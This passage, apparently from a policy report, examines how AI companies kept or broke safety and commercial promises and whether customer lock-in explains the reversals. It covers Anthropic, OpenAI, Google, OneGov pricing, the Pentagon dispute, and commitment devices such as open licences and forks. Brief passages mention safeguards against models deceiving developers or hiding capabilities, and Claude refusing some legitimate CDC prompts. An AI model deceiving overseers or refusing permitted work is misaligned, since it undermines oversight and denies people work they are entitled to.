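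Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have made the original promise. The company benefited from the promise because job candidates, governments and the public thought better of a developer that had agreed in advance to stop. Anthropic then openly withdrew it before it had to choose between pausing and using the exception for any model, so it never had to bear the burden of keeping the promise.

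Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, and some of the changes made it stricter. In April 2026, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause voluntarily. In May, it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

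Anthropic has also met several of its roadmap goals. By April it had launched the promised research projects on extreme security. In October it finished a system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of reaching that goal, so the goal was not an easy one.

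### A threshold arrives

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has met it if progress in AI capabilities has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The baseline is progress without much help from AI. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective each year, then at double the speed a year brings two years of progress and makes training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

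In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

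On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic withheld some of them to avoid helping other developers.

The old policy had a similar threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to secure the model against theft by hostile states, pause, or use its exception. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model has reached the current threshold, so the old policy might not have required a pause yet. But the company withdrew its promise less than nine months before the promise began to matter.

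Under the new policy, Anthropic has to record and monitor all its critical AI development work, run systematic tests of its models' behaviour and report the results to outside reviewers. These tasks are demanding, but the company can do them without slowing down.

Anthropic then slowed down, although its policy didn't require it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next model because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. The company had also restricted its own employees' use of a new model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

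Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He describes the six-week delay in releasing its next model as costly, but investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought the delay would cost less than an accident, or they may have been reacting to something else.

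Mowshowitz gives a more mixed account of Anthropic's record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

The delay shows that a company can hold a model back without having promised to. But outsiders can't rely on another voluntary delay, because Anthropic alone decides when to start or end one.

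### OpenAI's conditional safeguards

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In April 2025 the company added a clause, similar to Anthropic's exception, that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

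These conditions make the clause narrower than it first sounds, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The clause also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on the least careful of its serious competitors. Suppose it has four serious competitors, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, so OpenAI could consider weakening its safeguards in roughly one year out of three.

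If several companies have clauses like this, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards in turn. OpenAI did at least announce the clause before using it, so the public knows under what conditions the company might change its safeguards.

In the same update, OpenAI also stopped requiring safety tests for fine-tuned versions of its models unless it planned to release their weights. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI did publish the new text, but readers had to compare it with the old version to find the change.

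### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

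OpenAI never explained how it would measure the 20 percent or when during the four years it would provide the computing power, so it is hard to say how far the company fell short. The promise was also smaller than many people assumed, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and later had 1,000, the team was entitled to 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total.

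In August 2024, Altman said OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20 percent of its computing resources on safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the same promise OpenAI had made earlier, but the earlier promise was for long-term research that no customer was paying for. The new one also covers work such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell the product.

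OpenAI could still provide the promised computing power by its original deadline of July 2027, but the team that was meant to receive it no longer exists. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI reversed the promise in practice within ten months and then broadened the wording so that ordinary safety work would count.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might help people carry out serious attacks.

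The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without all the safeguards its framework required. It said the missing safeguards were those against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding what it could do. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

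OpenAI said it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that these protections were needed only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

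OpenAI kept its promise if its own reading of the framework is right. Under the Midas Project's reading, it broke a commitment that was still in force, which would be more serious than Anthropic's rewriting of its policy. The problem is that OpenAI wrote the framework and then explained what it meant after the release. It could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the wording first. People would then have known that the protections applied to fewer models than they thought, and could have objected before the release.

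The dispute also depends on the result of testing whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no direct measure of this, so it relied on indirect ones. When a safeguard applies only to models with two dangerous abilities, one uncertain measurement can keep it from applying.

### Google's weapons pledge and late reports

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google responded by publishing AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list covered weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

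Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post that day, two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The pledge had been unusually clear and made no exceptions for what rivals did. Google made its new principles public, but beyond a general argument about geopolitics, it said little about why a ban on weapons had been right in 2018 and wrong in 2025.

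The change mattered to employees as well as to the public. Some had presumably stayed at Google because of the pledge, and by 2025 a protest was less likely to change the company's policy. Google also had a growing reason to compete for military work. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Google's contract was tiny compared with its revenue, but it could lead to much more business. There is no public evidence that it would have violated the old pledge.

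Google was also late in keeping a much easier promise. It had agreed with the White House to publish safety reports for significant new models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. It published a short report on 16 April, 22 days later, and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments.

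Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It had earlier said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. But people could already use the model, and calling it experimental would not have protected them if it had been dangerous. Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for the reports, so it is hard to prove a breach. Still, the delay defeated much of the reports' purpose, because outsiders could not assess Google's tests before the public started using the model.

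OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 to developers without a safety report. It said the model didn't need one because it wasn't at the frontier. The White House text does exempt models that aren't at the frontier.

### Safeguards that came on when promised

Anthropic's use of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the clearest case of a company doing what its framework required. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

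OpenAI did much the same in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and switched on the safeguards for that level before release. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic's safeguards had a serious gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when its filters did not run on conversations between its models and the contractors it paid to provide feedback. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside companies that hired them did not screen people well enough to keep out even relatively unskilled attackers.

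The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards, which left 62. The company disclosed all this in its August 2026 Risk Report, one of the documents it had introduced when it dropped the commitment to pause.

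Anthropic kept its promise for the public, but for eleven months it left out a large group of users who could have bypassed the protection. Nothing suggests it did so to save money. Wang and colleagues would probably have given Anthropic the point for these safeguards during that period, because it described them in its public documents without mentioning the gap.

### What it cost to keep a promise

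Most of the promises that companies kept were affordable. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. An early version of the filters, which it tested in 2025, added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model and raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Despite this expense, the company could still launch the model and charge for it.

| Promise | What happened | Cost of keeping it |
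|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Kept, with a gap for contractors | More computing and some harmless requests blocked |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards | Kept | Probably similar |
| Anthropic's pause | Dropped | Lost sales and possibly its technical lead |
| Anthropic's security against hostile states | Became a recommendation | Unknown, but Anthropic considered it very high |
| OpenAI's computing power for research | Reportedly far short | A fifth of its 2023 supply, when chips were scarce |
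| Google's ban on weapons work | Dropped | Military contracts |
| Google's safety reports | Late | Staff time or a short delay |

Most of this fits the economic argument that firms break promises when keeping them becomes much more expensive. AI providers dropped promises that would have required them to give up sales, scarce chips or a lead over rivals, and kept those that let them go on selling. This helps explain why a company can improve its filters and abandon its commitment to pause in the same year.

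Neither Google's late report nor Anthropic's six-week delay fits this pattern. Google had little to lose by publishing on time, and Anthropic accepted a setback that no promise required. Pressure from employees, politicians and the press may have influenced both companies, as may their leaders' beliefs about the danger.

The comparison also relies heavily on what the companies say about their own costs. Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, so nobody knows how much business it would have lost by doing so. A company that wants to withdraw a promise has good reason to say that keeping it is impossible. Anthropic's strongest evidence is a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable governments from stealing model weights was "currently not possible". But the commitment that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was for security against hostile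 states, which is a lower standard.

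## Was lock-in the cause when AI providers went back on a promise?

A promise can become harder to keep for many reasons, such as a rival catching up, a chip shortage, a model that proves dangerous, or government intervention. Lock-in instead reduces what a provider loses by breaking the promise, because customers who depend on the provider are less likely to leave.

To judge what part lock-in played in a broken promise, we have to ask whether the provider would still have broken it if customers could have left easily. Suppose a provider could free $10 million worth of chips by retiring an old model earlier than it promised. If customers could leave easily, it would lose $15 million in profit by retiring the model, so it would keep the model running. If most customers were locked in, it would lose only $4 million, so it would retire the model. In that second case, the provider's motive is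 a shortage of chips, but it would have kept its promise if customers had been free to leave.

### The traces each cause should leave

If lock-in led a provider to break its promise, the provider should treat existing customers worse than new ones, who can still choose a rival. The change should most affect the customers who would find it hardest to switch. The provider should also keep the change despite complaints, since complaints do it little harm if the customers will stay anyway. The change should also come after customers have adopted the service, but this is weak evidence, because providers usually keep a promise for a while before withdrawing it.

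Companies that go back on a promise because of competition tend to mention their rivals, and several of them should make similar changes within a year or two. If the cause is a shortage of computing capacity, the provider should cut things like old models that few people use or flat-rate plans that attract heavy users. The cuts should affect new customers as well as existing ones, and the provider should relax its limits once it has more chips.

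If a provider goes back on a promise because it is worried about safety, we would expect it to restrict only the models or uses it considers dangerous, even if it loses sales, and to loosen the restriction when it finds a less disruptive safeguard. Government pressure is the easiest cause to identify because there is usually a dated order, as there was when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

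A company's own explanation for breaking a promise doesn't show whether lock-in was the cause, since no company will announce that it did so because its customers can't leave.

### Ten reversals compared

| Change | Who lost out | Stated reason | Could they leave? | Outcome | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reportedly withholds computing power from safety research, 2023–24 | Its researchers and the public | None | Researchers could resign | OpenAI broke up the team and broadened the promise | Scarce chips |
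| Google drops its ban on weapons work, February 2025 | Employees and the public | Democracies should lead in AI | Employees could resign | Stands | Competition or military demand |
| OpenAI lets itself relax safeguards if a rival lacks them, April 2025 | The public | Rivals' conduct | No | Stands | Competition |
| Anthropic narrows its protection against theft by insiders, May 2025 | The public | Called it minor | No | Stands | Undecided |
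| Anthropic cuts its retirement notice to 60 days, 2025 | API developers | None found | Most could, after retesting | Stands | Undecided |
| Anthropic trains on consumers' chats by default, August 2025 | Individual users | Better models and safeguards | Easily, or they could opt out | Stands | Probably competition |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | The public | Rivals would continue | No | Stands | Competition |
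| Anthropic ends zero retention for its strongest models, June 2026 | Banks, hospitals and law firms | Detecting misuse | Could use older models or a rival's | Exception after 12 weeks | Safety |
| Amazon allows shorter notice for some new models, September 2026 | Future customers | None found | Yes | Stands | Undecided |
| OpenAI halves its notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, October 2026 | API developers | None for the short notice | Harder with fine-tuned models | Date unchanged in early December | Undecided |

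Competition explains why providers weakened their promises about pausing and safeguards better than lock-in does. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited rivals as a reason, and reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar commitments. These promises mostly protected people who weren't customers, so making it easier for customers to switch providers would have done little to preserve the promises.

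Lock-in is a plausible cause in the two cases where developers got less notice. Anthropic applied its shorter notice period to models already in use and didn't draw attention to the change. OpenAI's shutdown most hurts customers with fine-tuned models, who would find it hardest to switch providers. But a shortage of chips would explain both cases equally well, because old models occupy chips that could run newer ones. Anthropic also gives only 60 days' notice to new customers, who aren't yet locked in. If either company returned to six months' notice once it had plenty of chips, that would point to the shortage, as would internal records showing that old models had been using much of its capacity.

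Amazon did the opposite of what lock-in would lead us to expect, because it shortened its notice only for some newer models.

Anthropic made an exception to its data retention rule for important customers who could go elsewhere, whereas Reddit and Twitter had held firm when developers had no alternative. Anthropic announced the exception thirteen days after OpenAI offered zero retention on its own strongest models. It must have started designing its new scheme before then, so OpenAI's offer probably affected the timing more than the design.

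When Anthropic began training on consumers' chats, users' inertia probably mattered more than the difficulty of switching providers, since users could keep their chats out of training by changing one setting. Google already trained on its users' chats by default, so Anthropic had been going without a kind of data that a rival was using.

Lock-in may have been the deciding cause in two of the ten cases, but no public evidence proves that it was in either. The sample is too small and too skewed toward publicized cases to show how common each cause is.

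### Nearly free AI for the US government

A better test would follow customers who had just adopted a service at a very low price and see what the provider asked for when the offer ended. The US government created similar conditions in August 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, began announcing cheap AI offers under a programme called OneGov. ChatGPT Enterprise cost $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Claude also cost $1, and the distributor Carahsoft advertised that price until 10 August 2026. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini.

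The AI company Ask Sage filed a formal protest against the offers. It said such products usually cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025). At those prices, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year.

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access. Many of those people may never have used the tools. OpenAI counted more than a million users, including people in state and local government.

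Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, wrote in March 2026 that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She expected people to stay with what they knew because switching is a nuisance, though she didn't think the offers would technically tie agencies to one product.

| Product | Introductory price | How long it lasted | Terms afterwards |
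|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Until 30 September 2026 | Half the usual price per token until the end of 2028, no minimum spend |
| Claude | $1, per agency or per user in different accounts | Until 31 October 2026, after extensions | 40 percent off the usual price per token, no minimum spend |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Until 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not yet announced |

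Agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude now pay far more than $1. If 10,000 employees each used tokens with a list price of $10 a month, their agency would pay $600,000 a year at OpenAI's half-price rate. Lock-in should push the price above what an uncommitted customer would pay, but these agencies pay well below the list price. They can also cut their spending to nothing, because GSA (2026) says they face no platform fee or minimum order. Will (2026) reports in FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user.

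GSA won other protections too. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists a most-favoured pricing clause, which generally means comparable customers can't get a better price. OpenAI also has to report how much agencies use and save, and both sides will review progress after a year. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google had planned to charge per user when its offer ended, but has instead extended the $0.47 price twice.

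The move to charging by the token doesn't look like a way of exploiting dependent agencies either. Private companies were going through the same change, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). A free trial can also end simply because somebody has to pay for the computing. GSA itself began charging agencies in September 2026 for USAi, its own shared AI platform, which had been free (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

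Some agencies weren't dependent enough on the tools to be locked in. An industry group warned that they might drop useful ones because they hadn't budgeted for the full price, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026).

The worst version of Tillipman's prediction hasn't come true so far. But the government is an unusual customer, because it negotiated for all its agencies at once and three companies had offered it similar products for almost nothing. A small firm that depends on one provider has neither advantage. The providers may also still be investing in growth, since OpenAI says its new agreement extends access to about 23 million people. A harder test will come at the end of 2028, when OpenAI's discount expires and agencies will have used the tools for more than three years.

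Agencies' bills could also grow without another price increase. If its staff came to rely on AI and used three times as many tokens, the agency in the example above would pay $1.8 million a year. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop a promise, and Anthropic refused. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for these customers, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court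 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and couldn't enforce the limits by technical means.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

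On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from defence work and declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

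Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and GSA ended the $1 Claude offer, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told the courts it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

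As part of the government's case, a Pentagon memorandum pointed out that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", a problem that all customers of AI providers face. The memorandum also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made the Pentagon doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic said that this episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

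Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March, and GSA restored Claude to civilian agencies (GSA, 2026).

In her final ruling on 27 August, she noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic, which she found rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and should have heard the company's side first.

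The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. In response to Anthropic's point about the kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this law. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements.

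Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion, and thought it didn't apply to a supplier that openly enforced limits on its product. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower definition. But they disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Until then, the appeals ruling stands.

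The majority was right that a customer who needs new versions depends on what the provider decides to train into them. But every company that updates its models has this power, so the refusal to sign better explains why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

Lock-in played little part in the outcome. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, although it still wanted Anthropic to provide Claude for up to six months while it switched. Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though dropping them would have been far cheaper, at least in the short run. It may have expected to gain the trust of its staff and other customers, or its leaders may have thought the restrictions were right. Anthropic had already given up many other restrictions, so pressure from a large customer did have some effect.

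### When safety and access conflict

The Pentagon wanted fuller access to Claude than Anthropic's restrictions allowed. Ordinary safety filters can cause the same conflict by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

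The conflict is harder to resolve when a provider discovers that a model already in use is dangerous, because it may have promised both to give notice before a shutdown and to withdraw any model whose risks it can't control. OpenAI's safety exception to its notice commitment would let it withdraw the model without breaking its own rules, but customers would still lose the model without warning.

Suspending a model does more damage when more customers depend on it. If a suspension costs each customer $2,000 a day, a 19-day suspension like Fable's would cost 100 customers $3.8 million in total, and 10,000 customers $380 million. Even a provider that wants to keep its safety promises will find it harder to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses can't easily replace. Lock-in could therefore weaken a safety promise even if the provider never tries to exploit its customers' dependence.

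A provider can hold a model back more easily before anyone has built on it, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November 2026. Withholding an unreleased model breaks no promise about notice, but it can hurt customers if the provider has already scheduled the old model's retirement. A provider that has given 60 days' notice of a retirement and then finds the new model unsafe can either keep the old one running, which takes up chips, or leave customers with a weaker substitute. It could avoid this choice by releasing the replacement before announcing the retirement.

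Customers would also struggle to tell whether a company was keeping its best model to itself out of caution or self-interest, because doing so gives it the advantage over rivals that Besanson describes. A useful clue would be whether the company also restricts its own staff. Anthropic restricted its staff as well with a new model in November, but its hidden limits on Fable in June applied only to customers.

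## Which private arrangements have made earlier promises hold?

Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule after banks and other important customers objected, but most customers have far less influence. A company that wants people to believe its promises can give up some of its power in advance, by making a promise impossible to withdraw or by making sure customers can go elsewhere if it changes its mind. Companies have tried several such arrangements, mostly in software and computer chips, with mixed results.

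### Giving up the power to revoke

In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, released the Open Game License. It let other companies use the game's basic rules in their own products for free, and many small publishers built their businesses on it.

In its *FAQ* (2004), Wizards of the Coast assured users of its Open Game License that they could keep using an earlier version if they disliked a change. But the licence allowed them to use "any authorized version", and it didn't say whether Wizards could stop authorising an old one.

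In January 2023 a leaked draft showed that Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, planned to withdraw the open licence that let other publishers use its game rules. Under the new licence, publishers would have owed up to 25 percent of their annual sales above $750,000, so a publisher with sales of $1 million could have owed $62,500.

The old licence was perpetual under its own terms. The digital rights group EFF (2023) pointed out that a perpetual licence never expires, but the company that granted it may still be able to revoke it. EFF thought publishers who had already used the licence had a good contract-law argument for keeping it, while Wizards could refuse it to new ones. No court ruled on whether Wizards could revoke the licence.

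After customers cancelled their subscriptions to D&D Beyond, Wizards' online service, the company dropped the royalties. On 19 January it offered to put the core rules under a Creative Commons licence, one of a set of standard licences written by a nonprofit (Gordon, 2023). It still planned to withdraw the old licence. More than 15,000 people answered its survey about the plan, and 89 percent were unhappy about the withdrawal.

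On 27 January Wizards gave in completely, leaving the old licence alone and releasing the whole rules document under Creative Commons, as Morgan Lewis' *Dungeons and Dragons the Campaign for the Open Gaming License* (2023) recounts. In *OGL 1.0a & Creative Commons*, Brink wrote for the company, "We don't control that license and cannot alter or revoke it," a limit that would also bind any future owner of Wizards.

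The Open Gaming Foundation (2023) gave much of the credit for this outcome to pressure from the game's community. The protest forced Wizards to retreat, and the new licence made the retreat permanent. By contrast, Wizards had kept the power to revoke a separate licence for one of its trademarks, and it revoked that licence for everyone in 2008, when it released a new edition of the game, according to *Open Gaming* (2021), an essay on the history of these licences.

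The Creative Commons licence covers only the rules Wizards has released under it. Wizards promised to release its updated rules under the same licence and did so in 2025, according to D&D Beyond's *You Can Now Publish Your Own Creations Using the New Core Rules*. It says it will do the same with future versions (D&D Beyond's *SRD 5.2 is now available*), but that is an ordinary promise, which it could still break.

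AI developers give up the same power when they publish a model's weights, since they can't recall the copies. Some also give up the legal right to revoke permission to use them. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence states that its copyright grant is irrevocable, but Meta's Llama licence lets the company end the rights of a user who breaks its terms. Neither kind of licence obliges a developer to publish its next model, as companies that relied on Llama found when Meta turned to closed models.

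Published weights would have prevented many of the problems that model retirements caused. A firm that had fine-tuned an open model instead of GPT-4.1 could keep its version running after January 2027, on its own or rented machines.

### Creating a rival in advance

A company can also reassure customers by licensing a competitor to make its product, which is called second sourcing. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed why a monopolist might gain from this. If setting up the product costs customers a lot, they may stay away for fear of hold-up, so a believable promise of later competition can increase the monopolist's profit.

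Suppose a firm's product costs 2 a year to supply and is worth 10 a year to a customer, who will use it for two years. The firm will charge 10 in the second year unless there is a second supplier, in which case competition will push that year's price down to 2. The table shows the most the firm can charge in the first year, assuming it can't pay people to take the product.

| Customer's setup cost | Second supplier in year two | Price in year one | Price in year two | Firm's profit |
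|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | Yes | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | No | No sale | No sale | 0 |
| 12 | Yes | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If setup costs the customer 6, the firm can make up for a high second-year price by charging less in the first year, so it gains nothing by inviting a rival. If setup costs 12, even a free first year won't persuade the customer, who would spend 12 to get something worth 10 and then gain nothing in the second year. The firm can then sell the product only if the customer trusts that the second-year price will be low.

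The best-known example is the agreement between Intel and AMD. IBM used an Intel chip in its first personal computer, launched in 1981, and wanted more than one company to be able to make the chip. In 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement to exchange chip designs with AMD, which later made several generations of Intel's processors.

Intel then kept its 386 chip, launched in 1985, to itself. By then, much software ran only on Intel's designs, so computer makers would have found it hard to leave, and Intel had less need to reassure them. AMD began arbitration in 1987 but didn't sell its own version of the 386 until 1991, so customers waited about six years for a second supplier. The arbitrator awarded AMD $10 million plus interest and the right to use the disputed technology, and California's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1994. Despite the delay, the agreement helped create a rival that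 still sells compatible chips.

Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Having several sellers protects customers against a reseller's decisions, but not against Anthropic's, because every reseller depends on the developer. When GitHub closed its model service, developers could get many of the same models elsewhere. But Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied whichever cloud a customer used, and when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, no cloud could keep selling it.

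Resellers sometimes get customers more notice before a model is withdrawn. Amazon kept Claude Sonnet 4 available for four months after Anthropic shut it down on its own service. Presumably Amazon had negotiated the right to do this, which few individual customers could have done.

A second source in Intel's sense would be an independent company with its own copy of the model and the right to set its own prices. Customers of open-weight models already have second sources, because many companies compete to run the same model.

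### Keeping exit possible

Open-source licences let anyone copy and change a program's code. If the owner later adopts a stricter licence, other people can take the last version released under the old one and develop it separately, as a "fork". Customers who dislike the new terms can then switch to the fork with little adjustment.

Some owners had promised never to make such a change. In 2018 Elastic said it would never change the licence on the open-source code of its search engine, Elasticsearch, and the company behind the database Redis said its core would always keep its permissive licence. Both later broke these promises, complaining that cloud companies were earning money from the software without contributing enough in return.

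| Software | Stricter licence | Fork | What the owner did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | January 2021 | OpenSearch, led by Amazon | Added an open-source option in August 2024 |
| Terraform, which sets up cloud services | August 2023 | OpenTofu, backed by smaller companies | Had not restored the old licence when IBM bought the company in February 2025 |
| Redis, a database | March 2024 | Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle | Added an open-source option in May 2025 |

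Elastic and Redis only partly reversed their licence changes. The open-source licence they added requires anyone who offers a modified version online to publish the changes, which the original licences didn't. Elastic's founder said the stricter licence had served its purpose, because Amazon was now committed to its own fork. So the forks may not have forced either company to reverse. The forks helped customers more by being available within months, whereas Elastic took over three and a half years to add an open-source licence.

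A fork needs maintainers, and large cloud companies had the engineers and a commercial reason to maintain OpenSearch and Valkey. Developers can also fork an open-weight model by training it further and running it themselves. But they can't easily produce its successor, because a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and the original developer rarely publishes the training data. A fork therefore protects customers well against losing their current model but does little to stop them from falling behind as newer models are released.

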